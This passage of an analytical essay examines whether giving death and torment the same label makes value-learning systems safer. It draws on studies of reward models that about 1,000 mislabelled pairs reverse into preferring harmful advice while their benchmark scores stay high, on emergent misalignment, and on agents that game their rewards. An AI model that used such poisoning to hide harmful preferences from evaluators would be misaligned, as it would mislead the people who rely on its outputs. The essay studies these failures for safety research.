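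As a control, they trained the same models on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. They then tested all the models on 799 new pairs from eight subjects, including law, careers and home safety. A different language model wrote these pairs, so a reward model couldn't do well just by recognising the style of the language model that wrote the training pairs. The table gives the results for the Llama-based model.

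| | Original | Politeness training | Harmful medical training | Harmful financial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers harmful advice in the seven subjects other than the training subject | 0% | 7.7% | 86.0% | 97.3% |
| Average score of sound advice minus harmful advice | 37.1 | 3.0 | -2.6 | -3.6 |
| Prefers harmful answers to open-ended questions | 0.5% | 0.1% | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The Qwen-based model also reversed. But the effect varied by subject. After harmful medical training, the Llama-based model preferred every harmful answer about home safety but only 55% of those about relationships.

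An ordinary benchmark would have shown little sign of the problem. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the Llama-based model fell from 83.8% to 78.5% after the medical training and to 79.0% after the financial training, but both scores were still higher than the unmodified Qwen-based model's. Anyone who looked at GPT-2's explicit stories would have been alarmed, but a developer choosing a reward model by benchmark score could easily have picked one of these retrained models.

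The benchmark also shows that training hadn't simply reversed the models. They still scored 85% to 90% on its safety questions, and their average score on the open-ended questions still favoured the sound answer. After the financial training, the model preferred the harmful answer 90% of the time for a question about a husband but only 3% of the time for one about historical figures. Puri and Prakash conclude that the models had probably learned something narrower than a general preference for harm. The models seem to have come to prefer plausible bad advice, but mostly not more blatant harm.

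The scores also shrank considerably. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 37 between two answers means the higher-scoring one is practically certain to be preferred, whereas a gap of 3 means a probability of about 95%. The reversed models therefore preferred harmful advice much less strongly than the originals had preferred sound advice. This weaker preference offers limited protection against a maximiser. Some developers, including Ziegler and colleagues, also rescale a reward model's scores before using them, which would undo part of the shrinkage.

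Politeness training shrank the gap almost as much but left the order mostly intact. It made the model prefer harmful advice slightly more often, perhaps because the politer answers, like the harmful ones, tended to be more reassuring and less specific.

Puri and Prakash traced the change to two effects inside the network. An answer's score depends on the angle between its representation and a fixed direction, and angles below 90° give positive scores. In the original Llama-based model, sound answers averaged 77.9° and harmful ones 92.8°. Politeness training brought the two averages within 1.2° of each other, but sound answers still had the smaller angle. The harmful training also brought the averages together, but harmful answers ended up with the smaller angle, by 1.05° to 1.42°.

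In both models, the gap between the angles narrowed before the preference reversed. After 10 of 63 training steps, the Llama-based model had trained on only 160 pairs, and the gap had already narrowed by 70%. At that stage, it preferred the harmful answer in 8.1% of the test pairs after medical training and 3.3% after financial training.

Nobody trained a language model on these reversed scores, so the experiment leaves out the last step of the GPT-2 case. Almost every result also comes from a single training run, and language models wrote all the advice.

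### Why a few wrong labels spread

Work on reversing reward models extends an earlier finding about language models. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure computer code and found that the models also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later studies, which Puri and Prakash review, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice instead of insecure code, in models with as few as 500 million parameters.

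Several groups have looked for the cause. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different kinds of narrow harm changes a model's activations in much the same direction, and that removing this direction can suppress the bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced the effect to internal features associated with misaligned personas. A further study by Soligo's group found that models can learn only the narrow lesson if training penalises them for changing their other behaviour. Without that penalty, they learn the broad lesson because it fits the training data better for the same amount of change to the network and survives disturbances better.

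Wrong labels may therefore do disproportionate damage, since training can fit them most easily by reversing something general that the network has learned. This is also a problem for merged labels, because if a network represents many harms along one shared direction, reversing that direction raises all their scores. Torment would then score higher than death if it lay further along that direction.

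Reward models seem easier to reverse than the language models they come from. Puri and Prakash used the same 1,000 pairs to train the Llama language model. Before this training, the model assigned a higher probability to the harmful answer in 24.8% of the test pairs. Training on the harmful answers alone raised this to between 54% and 56%, and training on full pairs raised it to between 67% and 71%. The reward model reached at least 87.6% on the same test. The comparison isn't exact, because one measure uses the probability of a text and the other uses a score. But a reward model outputs a single number, whereas a language model chooses among thousands of possible words at every step, so a small change could plausibly reverse more of the reward model's behaviour.

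Harmful labels aren't always necessary for emergent misalignment. Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating at tasks, after removing any that contained harmful behaviour, and still found it. A developer who checks labels only for obviously harmful choices could miss such data.

### Putting a number on separation

Yudkowsky doesn't propose a way to measure separation, but one option is to count how many wrong examples it takes to reverse a preference. For the Llama-based reward model, that number is somewhere between 160 and 1,000 pairs. Even 1,000 is only about one pair for every 26,000 in the original training data. Puri and Prakash can't give a more precise number because they used 1,000 pairs in nearly every run and didn't test a range of smaller numbers.

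A thousand wrong labels would be very unlikely if each required a separate mistake, but a single swapped column in a data file could produce them all at once. The GPT-2 bug involved no wrong labels. The number of wrong labels a design can tolerate measures its resistance to bad data, but not to a stray minus sign, so any useful figure for separation has to specify the kind of error.

The gap between scores is another possible measure. Politeness training reduced it from 37 to 3 while the model still got most of the answers right. If a smaller gap is easier to reverse, ordinary training could bring a system much closer to reversal without a noticeable loss of accuracy. Researchers could test this by giving a reward model politeness training, then training it on harmful pairs and checking whether it took fewer pairs to reverse. Puri and Prakash suggest a related test, in which training on harmful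 pairs has to preserve the original gap.

These measurements all concern the boundary between sound and harmful advice. Yudkowsky's proposal is about the order of bad outcomes, so testing it requires at least two grades of them. Researchers could test it harmlessly with product reviews that have star ratings. They would train one reward model on separate labels for one-star and two-star reviews, and another on a single "bad" label for both. They would then reverse each model's scores and use each set of reversed scores to train a language model to write reviews.

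If separate labels preserve the order and the penalty for unnatural text is weak, the first language model should write almost only one-star reviews. If merging works, the second should write one-star and two-star reviews in roughly the same proportion as before training. If the second model also shifts strongly towards one-star reviews, merging has failed because the reward model has extended the trend from better reviews.

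Researchers could also measure how easily the lost distinction returns. They would train the merged-label reward model on direct comparisons between one-star and two-star reviews and count how many it needed to rank new ones correctly. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models in a similar way. If ten comparisons were enough, a few stray labels could undo the merger, but if it took ten thousand, the merger would be a substantial barrier. The number would probably be small for a reward model built on a language model, because the language model has already learned that one star is worse than two.

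## What goes wrong when a system cannot tell death from worse?

Giving death and torment the same label helps only if something reverses the system's objective or someone threatens the system. When everything works as designed, it does harm, because a system that scores the two equally will risk torment for a slightly better chance of an outcome its labellers would call good.

### A slightly better chance of success

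Suppose a disaster threatens everyone, and a system has to choose between two plans. Plan A uses a shelter that saves everyone 90% of the time and otherwise lets them die quickly. Plan B uses an untested life-support machine that saves everyone 91% of the time and otherwise leaves them alive in lasting agony.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of flourishing | 90% | 91% |
| Chance of everyone's quick death | 10% | 0% |
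| Chance of lasting torment | 0% | 9% |
| Score with good = 1 and bad = 0 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Expected value under V | 90 | 1 |

The two-label system picks plan B because it has the lower chance of a bad outcome. Under V, plan B's 9% chance of torment subtracts 90 points, which cancels almost all of the plan's gains. The system may predict the torment accurately, but that prediction has no effect on the score.

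Plan A is better as long as torment is worth less than about -11, so the example doesn't depend on torment being as bad as -1,000. At -1,000, a system that used V would replace plan A's 10% chance of death with a chance of torment only if the chance of torment were below about 0.9%, while the two-label system would do so at any chance below 10%.

### Clipped rewards in Atari games

Merging outcomes of different sizes has already changed what real systems learn. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues introduced DQN, a program that learned to play many Atari games with the same settings. Some games award points in ones and others in thousands, which makes it hard to use the same settings for all of them, so the researchers clipped every reward to between -1 and 1. In Ms. Pac-Man, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600, but after clipping each counts as 1.

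van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art. It rescales the numbers that the network has to predict to a similar size in every game, while preserving the differences between large and small rewards. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped agent had no preference for ghosts over pellets. The agent trained with Pop-Art learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher.

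Restoring the true rewards didn't always help. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and starts the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and scored more in the long run. van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents considering only the next dozen or so seconds. Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games, and the median difference was only 0.4%.

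So clipping did little harm on average. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) explains that an agent trained on clipped rewards often tries to collect rewards as frequently as possible instead of maximizing their total, and that how much this matters depends on the game. Giving death and torment one label would also do little harm if every plan that made one less likely made the other less likely too. It does harm when a system has to choose between them, as with plans A and B, and such choices could be too rare to affect an average.

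Developers also have less need to clip rewards than they did in 2015. In *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), a single agent learned all 57 games and reached a median of 101% of human performance without clipping and 110% with it. A similar agent without Pop-Art scored close to 0% on unclipped rewards. Stable training no longer requires developers to merge death and torment, so anyone who does so today needs a safety reason.

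### Suffering as an unconstrained variable

Plan B could include a switch that painlessly ends life support if the machine fails. Suppose adding the switch lowers the chance of success from 91% to 90.9%. Under V, the switch raises the plan's value from 1 to 90.9. The two-label system leaves the switch out because it would lower the plan's score from 0.910 to 0.909.

Soares quotes a general warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that if an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimiser "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". In plan B, the unconstrained variable is suffering, and preventing it means giving up a little of something that does affect the score.

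Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a version of this claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute at once. If its optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

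Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at about 6.8 each, for a total of about 17.6. As the system increases revenue and engagement at the expense of the other two, the total rises until all four amounts are 5, when it reaches 20. If the system continues until diversity and well-being reach zero, the total falls to about 14.1. An incomplete objective can therefore look successful for some time before it does harm.

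Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, under two conditions, pursuing any fixed objective that leaves something out eventually makes the person worse off by any given amount. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead somewhere impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far.

If a system is indifferent to suffering and its only goal is to acquire resources, killing people frees more resources than keeping them alive in pain. This fits Yudkowsky's premise that worse-than-death outcomes are a small target. Torment becomes more likely if suffering is useful to the system, for example as a threat that makes people obey, or if its objective rewards keeping people alive but not keeping them comfortable. A system could learn such an objective from badly chosen labels.

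### When nobody shows the system torment

In the choice between plans A and B, the system at least counts torment as bad. It might not do so if labellers never gave it an example. Suppose everyone is dead in all the outcomes marked "bad" and alive in all those marked "good". The learner can fit these labels perfectly by checking whether people are alive. As before, let a be the share of people alive, and suppose the learned log-odds are

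f = -2 + 4a

Quick death scores -2, while flourishing and torment both score 2. The system would therefore choose certain torment over a 99% chance of flourishing and a 1% chance of quick death, even though nothing had reversed its objective.

More examples of the same kind wouldn't help. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows that several reward functions can often fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited. This is harmless if they all lead to the same result. Here, a score that counts only survival and one that also counts suffering agree on every training example, but they lead to very different results once a system can keep people alive in agony.

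People have to be alive to flourish, so a system that rewards survival alone treats a means as an end. Van Roy (2025) gives an example of this mistake in the lecture notes *Reward Learning*. An agent passes through an unpleasant state, where it loses 1 point, to reach a valuable goal, and each success is followed by a long wait. Suppose the goal is worth 20 points and the wait lasts 100 steps, but the designers mistakenly reward the unpleasant state with 1 point. Pursuing the goal then earns about 0.2 points per step, while staying in the unpleasant state earns 1. An agent that maximises this reward stays there forever and, by the true reward, averages a loss of 1 point per step, the worst possible result.

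*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives a formal result for a small, deliberately chosen example, but Van Roy also describes a real case. Researchers fitted a reward function to people's choices between short clips of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. A player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, so people presumably preferred clips that showed the player climbing it. The trained agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

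Rewarding survival also creates the situation that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn about. The system can no longer save resources by killing people, but it can still do so by neglecting their comfort. Any resources it uses to relieve pain could instead make people's survival slightly more certain.

The proposal's central dilemma is whether to train the learner on examples of people who are alive and in torment, labelled as bad. Without such examples, survival alone fits the labels, so the system may cause torment by mistake. If they are included, the learner needs some feature that distinguishes torment from flourishing, which merging the labels was supposed to keep out of the objective. The system would then have learned to recognise torment, and a fault could make it seek torment.

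Adding the earlier measure of suffering, s (10 for torment), with a weight w shows how little room there is between the two dangers:

f = -2 + 4a - ws

Torment now scores 2 - 10w, so the system rates it as bad if w is above 0.2. If w is above 0.4, torment scores below death, and a reversed system would seek it. A weight between 0.2 and 0.4 avoids both problems but penalizes suffering too little. Even at 0.4, the system would rate an outcome as good if everyone were alive with suffering at 4.9. If labellers mark suffering at 3 as bad, w has to be above about 0.67 to match them, and torment then scores below -4.6.

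A score that stopped falling once suffering passed a certain level could avoid this conflict, but the labels alone don't favour that score over one that keeps falling as suffering increases.

### Serious cases hidden inside one label

The system may not learn to recognise torment reliably, even if the training data includes examples of it. Researchers in medical imaging call a similar problem hidden stratification, in which one label covers several kinds of case and good average results hide poor results on one of them.

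*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 labels, one of which was collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain, a tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain.

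The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gets 0.5. The network got 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with drains and only 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall figure mostly reflected accuracy on patients already being treated, who are in far less danger than untreated patients.

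Death could play the same role in value learning as the chest drain did here. If death is easy to recognise and appears in most of the bad examples, a learner may rely on it and miss torment.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the same pattern in a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures. It detected 90.0% of subtle ones, so it missed them about five times as often as fractures in general. Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so the lower detection rate for them had little effect on the overall rate.

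Another test used bone X-rays that people had labelled "normal" or "abnormal", which is close to a good-or-bad scheme. On the same measure as before, a network scored 0.98 on images that showed metal hardware but only 0.76 on those that showed degenerative joint disease. The researchers thought this failure was unlikely to harm patients, since the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. Hidden failures aren't always serious, but nobody could tell from the overall score of 0.91 whether this one was.

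Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) explain in *No Subclass Left Behind* why models can perform poorly on rare subclasses. Ordinary training reduces the average error, and getting a rare subclass right barely changes that average. In one of their mathematical examples, accuracy on the rarest subclass falls towards zero as it becomes rarer, although a method that focuses on the worst-performing subclass would still classify it almost perfectly.

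In one experiment, a network classified people in photographs as blond or not blond. Only 6% of the blond people were men. The network was right 95.7% of the time overall but only 40.3% of the time on its worst subclass. Sohoni and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to guess the subclasses from the network's internal representations, and trained a new network to do better on the worst cluster. This raised accuracy on the worst subclass to 53.7%, compared with 89.3% when they trained with subclass labels supplied by people.

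Neither method helped with the group of skin lesions that doctors had found difficult enough to need a biopsy. The score for these lesions stayed at about 0.875, compared with 0.957 for all lesions under ordinary training. Some subclasses are hard to classify because they resemble cases in the other category, and better labels can't always fix that.

These repairs give the training process an estimate of which subclass each example belongs to. Applied to value labels, they would help a system recognise torment, but they would also restore some of the information that merging the labels removed.

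Sohoni and colleagues also note that a network must treat two subclasses alike if it can't distinguish them. So if a system correctly calls death bad but wrongly calls torment good, it must already represent some difference between the two.

More recent research suggests that these failures remain hard to find. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that they don't always follow the categories developers have recorded, yet many methods for protecting small groups assume the groups are already known. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that detectors for unusual images can miss subtle changes. Clustering has a different weakness, because training encourages networks to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to the label. If death and torment are both labeled "bad", the ignored variation could include whatever distinguishes torment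 from death.

### Possible ways out of the dilemma

Soares suggests having the system ask its operators about gaps in its labels, but warns that this is difficult to do well. The system might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether happy-looking people need brains. It would also need a concept of torment before it could ask about torment. If it did ask, operators could answer "avoid that" without ranking torment against death, and that answer would prevent the mistake about survival.

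*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) suggests a way for a system to be cautious about things its designer never considered. In its example, Alice designs a robot's reward for places without lava. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour there, so the robot should consider the two rewards equally likely to be what she wants. A cautious robot would then avoid lava even though Alice never mentioned it, and a cautious system could avoid torment for the same reason.

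The effect of a sign flip on such a system depends on where the flip occurs. If it reverses each possible reward before the system looks for the worst case, the system still tends to avoid anything unfamiliar. If it reverses the final, cautious score, the system seeks out unfamiliar extremes, which could include torment.

Yudkowsky's proposal to whitelist side effects needs no examples because it rules out most changes to the world. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a similar rule works in their model. If the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute constant, and its objective matches the person's values for the remaining attributes, any improvement in its score is a real improvement. But they accept that it is hard to keep a robot from affecting a large and unknown set of attributes. A whitelisted system might also have to choose between two small risks of forbidden effects. If it counted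 all such effects equally, it would again choose plan B.

They also consider letting people update the objective as the robot works. This can guarantee steady improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the robot can do enormous damage for a tiny gain, switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. To prevent torment, people would need to correct the objective before the harm began, and the correction might have to mention suffering.

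Labellers could also teach the system more about what makes an outcome good. Suppose they show it people in a painless, permanent coma and label that bad. The learner might then look for people who are able to live their lives freely. If c is 1 when they can and 0 when they can't, one possible score is

f = -6 + 4a + 4c

Flourishing scores 2, torment -2 and death -6, assuming people in torment can't live freely. The system normally avoids torment, and a sign flip makes it seek death rather than torment. This is a promising way to reduce the conflict, but it depends on what the learner learns from the examples. If people could move about freely while in agony, that outcome would score 2, the same as flourishing. The learner might also use features related to suffering that it acquired before any labelling.

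Developers could instead keep examples of torment out of training and use them only for testing. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that developers can look for hidden failures this way without relabelling the training data. A system that passed would have classified those examples as bad without having learned from them. If it failed, developers would have to discard it or train it on similar examples, which would bring back the dilemma. The test would also cover only the kinds of torment someone had thought to include.

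For a limited task AGI, combining whitelisting with a separate test seems the most plausible of these approaches, because the system would rarely need to judge such outcomes itself. This combination suits a general assistant less well, for the same reasons that its training text is hard to filter.

### Comparing the risks

Merging can lower the chance of torment from a reversed objective or from extortion. It can raise the chance that a system accepts torment because it is indifferent, as with plan B, or because it misclassifies torment as good. If the aim is to make torment less likely, merging helps only if

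reduction in the chance of torment through reversal or extortion > increase in the chance of torment through indifference or misclassification

The numbers in the table below are invented and show chances per million.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torment through reversal or extortion, with separate labels | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Share of that risk removed by merging | 90% | 10% | 90% |
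| Reduction in risk | 90 | 10 | 9 |
| Increase through indifference or misclassification | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Net change in the chance of torment | -70 | +10 | +11 |

In case 1, merging the labels helps. In case 2, it removes little of the risk, perhaps because the score still ranks torment below death. In case 3, it works well, but reversal and extortion were already unlikely. Nobody has measured these quantities for a system capable of causing such outcomes.

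Choices like the one between plans A and B could matter even if they are rare. Picking plan B adds a 9% chance of torment, so a 1-in-4,500 chance of facing that choice would account for the increase of 20 per million. A 1-in-1,000 chance would cancel the benefit in case 1.

The inequality also gives all torment the same weight. A reversed system that deliberately made things as bad as possible might cause far more suffering than one that neglected people. If torment from reversal or extortion were ten times as bad on average, the reductions in cases 2 and 3 would count as 100 and 90 against an increase of 20, and merging would help in both. Merging could also change how often a system causes death or fails at useful tasks, so a full comparison would include those effects.

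## How finely should people label bad outcomes?

A developer can merge some outcomes and keep others separate. For example, labellers could distinguish ten kinds of injury but give death and torment the same label. How much detail is worth collecting depends partly on whether people can supply it consistently.

### What labellers can do

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues asked people to rate text with a number. People struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, and tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, so the researchers collected comparisons instead.

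Comparisons were noisy too. As mentioned earlier, the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time and with their hired labellers 38% of the time. When the choice was between summaries, they agreed with the labellers 46% of the time. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected from guessing and 1 is perfect agreement, these figures are 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28. The labellers had written instructions and about 100 example comparisons.

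People can also be unsure which of two things they prefer. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, showed people pairs of computer-generated images. People answered "unsure" about half the time when asked which image was better overall, and 83% of the time when asked which was more disturbing, perhaps because few of the images were disturbing.

These were mostly close calls, and people can presumably rank a quick death against lasting torture much more reliably. Consistent labels are harder to get for outcomes that some people consider slightly better than death and others slightly worse.

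### Where "dead or worse" begins

Yudkowsky's rule requires labellers to know which outcomes count as "dead or worse". Between July 2015 and March 2016, Rubin, Buehler and Halpern asked 180 seriously ill patients in a Philadelphia hospital to compare health conditions with death. Patients chose from five answers, ranging from "worse than death" to "much better than death", according to CHIBE's *What do hospitalized patients say would be worse than death*, an account by one of the researchers.

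HealthExec's *Survey asks seriously ill patients* reports that 68.9% of patients rated bowel and bladder incontinence as equal to or worse than death, 67.2% gave that rating to needing a breathing tube to live, and 53.9% gave it to needing round-the-clock care. More than 70% thought life in a wheelchair was somewhat or much better than death.

If a developer labelled these conditions by majority vote, incontinence would get the same label as death. A medical system trained on those labels would have no basis for ranking survival with incontinence above death, even if its objective worked as designed.

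The patients' answers may not predict how they would feel later. Daily Briefing's *What's worse than death?* (2016) reports the researchers' warning that patients may underestimate their ability to adapt. *Should We Provide Life-Sustaining Treatments to Patients* adds that people who call a condition "worse than death" don't necessarily mean that a patient in it would rather be dead.

The boundary also depends on how the question is framed. *Does context matter?* studied how people in three countries value health states from a standard questionnaire that covers five kinds of problem, each at five levels. It compared answers given without context to answers about a patient with three months to live and limited support.

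| Country | States valued as worse than dead, no context | With three months to live and limited support |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 15.5% | 32.5% |
| Ireland | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| UK | 12.2% | 24.6% |

A developer could reduce these disagreements by setting the boundary in advance. The instructions could reserve "dead or worse" for death and a few extreme conditions, and put all other injuries and any doubtful cases in Yudkowsky's separate category of bad fates to describe to operators. Operators could still reject a plan that led to a doubtful case. But the instructions would have to name some outcomes worse than death, so the developer would need to keep those instructions out of the system's training text.

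The hospital survey also used a coarse label. Patients could say that a condition was worse than death but not how much worse, so conditions slightly worse than death and far worse than death got the same answer.

### What a stroke trial can miss

Medical researchers have sometimes given death and a terrible outcome the same score. Stroke trials often use the modified Rankin scale, which runs from 0 for no symptoms to 6 for death. The scale always ranks death as the worst outcome, but some people would rather die than be bedridden, incontinent and completely dependent on others, according to *Health Utility Weighting of the Modified Rankin Scale*. An expert group therefore recommended weighting the levels by how people value them. DAWN, a trial of removing blood clots from the brain, used a weighted scale as one of its two main measures.

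The table shows DAWN's weights beside the averages that *A systematic review and meta-analysis of health utility values* calculated from four studies. In those studies, 1 is perfect health and 0 is death.

| Level | Patient's condition | Weight in DAWN | Average value in four studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No symptoms | 10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | Symptoms but no significant disability | 9.1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | Slight disability | 7.6 | 0.73 |
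| 3 | Needs some help but can walk alone | 6.5 | 0.54 |
| 4 | Can't walk or manage bodily needs alone | 3.3 | 0.26 |
| 5 | Bedridden and needs constant care | 0 | -0.04 |
| 6 | Dead | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a new drug keeps alive 10 out of every 100 patients who would otherwise have died, but leaves all 10 bedridden. The average score on DAWN's scale would be the same as if the drug had done nothing. It would also be the same if the drug killed 10 patients who would otherwise have survived bedridden.

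Giving the two outcomes the same weight looks reasonable on average, because -0.04 is close to 0. But the values for level 5 in the four studies behind that average were -0.17, -0.15, 0.08 and 0.11, so whether the first drug would help or harm patients depends on which study's value is used. Yudkowsky's merger is much more drastic because it combines outcomes that people value very differently, such as the 0 and -1,000 in the running example.

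Some trials merge more levels. *Pioglitazone in spontaneous subarachnoid hemorrhage*, a plan for a trial of a drug for bleeding around the brain, labels levels 0 to 3 "good" and levels 4 to 6 "poor". Having a patient survive at level 4 instead of dying is worth 0.26 on the pooled estimates, but it wouldn't change the number of good outcomes. *Patient centered outcomes in stroke* notes that splitting the scale in two also makes a real effect harder to detect.

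Researchers who group outcomes can lose less information by also keeping the detailed labels. The pioglitazone team planned to record all seven levels before sorting patients into two groups. *Plasma neuropeptide Y levels and adverse clinical outcomes after acute ischaemic stroke* combines death and major disability in its main measure but also reports each separately.

Recording detailed categories and merging them later is good practice in medicine, but it would weaken a safety margin in value learning. If labellers recorded death and torment separately, a mistake as simple as loading the wrong column could let the distinction into training. Labellers would therefore have to use one label for both from the start. A developer who needed detailed labels for testing could collect them separately and keep them away from the training system.

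### Grading preferences

Coarse labels can also make a learner perform worse. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, using labels with more options than "A is better" and "B is better". Their three-level scheme adds "the same", and their five-level scheme also adds "slightly better" and "slightly worse".

Each label stands for a number from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues assume that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. If 80% prefer it, for instance, labellers using three levels could choose "better" (1) 60% of the time and "the same" (0.5) 40% of the time, which averages 0.8. Under this assumption, they prove that a reward model is less likely to fit random noise when trained on graded labels than on binary ones.

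They then trained two small reward models on labels simulated from the scores of a much larger reward model. In the "exact share" row, the learner receives the larger model's predicted preference directly.

| Labels | Llama-based model, accuracy on a separate benchmark | Gemma-based model, accuracy on a separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
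| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the improvement came from adding a third level. The number of levels made little difference on new examples from the same dataset as the training data, where every version scored between 93% and 94%.

Giving death and torment the same label breaks the assumption behind this result. If 95% of people prefer death to torment, an unbiased set of labels must average 0.95, but Yudkowsky's rule would fix the label at 0.5. Collecting more labels wouldn't correct the error, because the rule causes it.

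A second experiment suggests that a reward model can be trained on many ties without losing much accuracy. Liu and colleagues kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share that were ties. With up to 75% ties, models were about as accurate as those trained without any, and sometimes more accurate. With 100% ties, accuracy fell to between 34% and 49%, because a model can fit such data by giving every answer the same score. A rule that ties only death and torment would probably have little effect on a reward model's general accuracy, though the experiment didn't include ties between outcomes that people value so differently.

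Even five levels wouldn't record how much is at stake, because they would measure how much people agree, as Bradley-Terry scores do. Liu and colleagues suggest telling labellers that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the answer.

Developers don't always use the detail they collect. According to Liu and colleagues, labellers for Meta's Llama 3 chose among four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". In training, Meta then treated the top two as the same and discarded the rest.

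### Partial credit and rating scales

*ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to use external tools and found that partial credit helped. A correct request has to name the right tool, include the right settings and give each the right value. The most detailed reward gave credit for each of these, and the coarsest gave credit only if the whole set of requests was exactly right.

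Under the coarsest reward, an almost correct request earned nothing, just like a hopeless one. With this reward, overall accuracy on a standard test of tool use fell from 46.2% to 36.7% for a small Qwen model and from 44.1% to 36.0% for a Llama model. A larger Qwen model lost only 1.6 points. Rewards also rose more slowly during training, which Qian and colleagues attribute to the models rarely getting useful feedback.

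In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that a coarser scale worked better. They trained a language model to judge which of two answers to a coding or mathematics problem was correct. The model rated each answer, and training rewarded it for rating the correct one higher. One comparison was between a scale from 0 to 10 and a four-point scale from "very confident" that an answer was incorrect to "very confident" that it was correct.

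On problems like those in training, the model's average success rate over 16 attempts was 37% with the longer scale and 56% with the shorter one. But with the longer scale, it judged slightly more problems correctly at least once in those 16 attempts (85% against 83%). The shorter scale therefore seems to have made the model more consistent without increasing the range of problems it could solve. Garg and colleagues suggest that tiny differences in partial credit gave the model too weak a signal to learn from.

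More detailed labels also didn't help when Collins and colleagues trained reward models for images. They used about 5,000 images, each rated by nine people for how satisfactory it was. One reward model learned directly from the average ratings. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether an image was distorted or showed the objects in its description, and combined them into a score. The direct model matched people's ratings of new images more closely, and its labels would have cost less to collect.

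The researchers then replaced people's ratings with an artificial rule based on three known qualities. A model that learned those three qualities did better than one that learned only the good-or-bad verdict. Learning other qualities as well helped little, and a model that learned only irrelevant ones did much worse.

### Why the findings differ

"Finer" means different things in these studies. Liu and colleagues added levels of preference, while Qian and colleagues split one judgement into parts. Garg and colleagues changed the scale the model used to give ratings, not the labels it learned from. In the image study, even the "coarse" label was an average of nine ratings on a four-point scale, and the finer labels described additional qualities.

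The quality of the extra detail probably explains much of the rest. In the tool experiment, every part that earned credit was part of a correct request. In the artificial image test, the three qualities completely determined the verdict. In the test with people's ratings, an AI system guessed at qualities that may not have been the ones people cared about. Each answer in the CoRPO experiment was either right or wrong, so a longer scale could express finer degrees of confidence but add no information about correctness.

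These results suggest that labeling torment separately from death would help a system learn V, because the labels would give accurate information about V. The added accuracy is also dangerous, because a system whose objective had its sign flipped would have a clearer worst outcome to pursue. None of the studies asked people to grade outcomes about as bad as death or worse.

### Rewarding the least bad attempt

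Detailed labels can go wrong even when nobody reverses them. Garg and colleagues were trying to fix GRPO, a common training method in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt is bad, training reinforces the least bad. In one of the paper's examples, a wrong judgement scored -1 in a group that averaged -1.125, so training made it more likely. In one early batch, 18% of all attempts were failures that training reinforced.

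Suppose a system makes eight simulated attempts at a task. Four end in death, which scores -1, and four end in torment, which scores -2. The deaths score above the average of -1.5, so training encourages the plans that lead to them. If people give both outcomes the same label, all eight attempts score -1. No attempt then differs from the average, so the system learns nothing from them.

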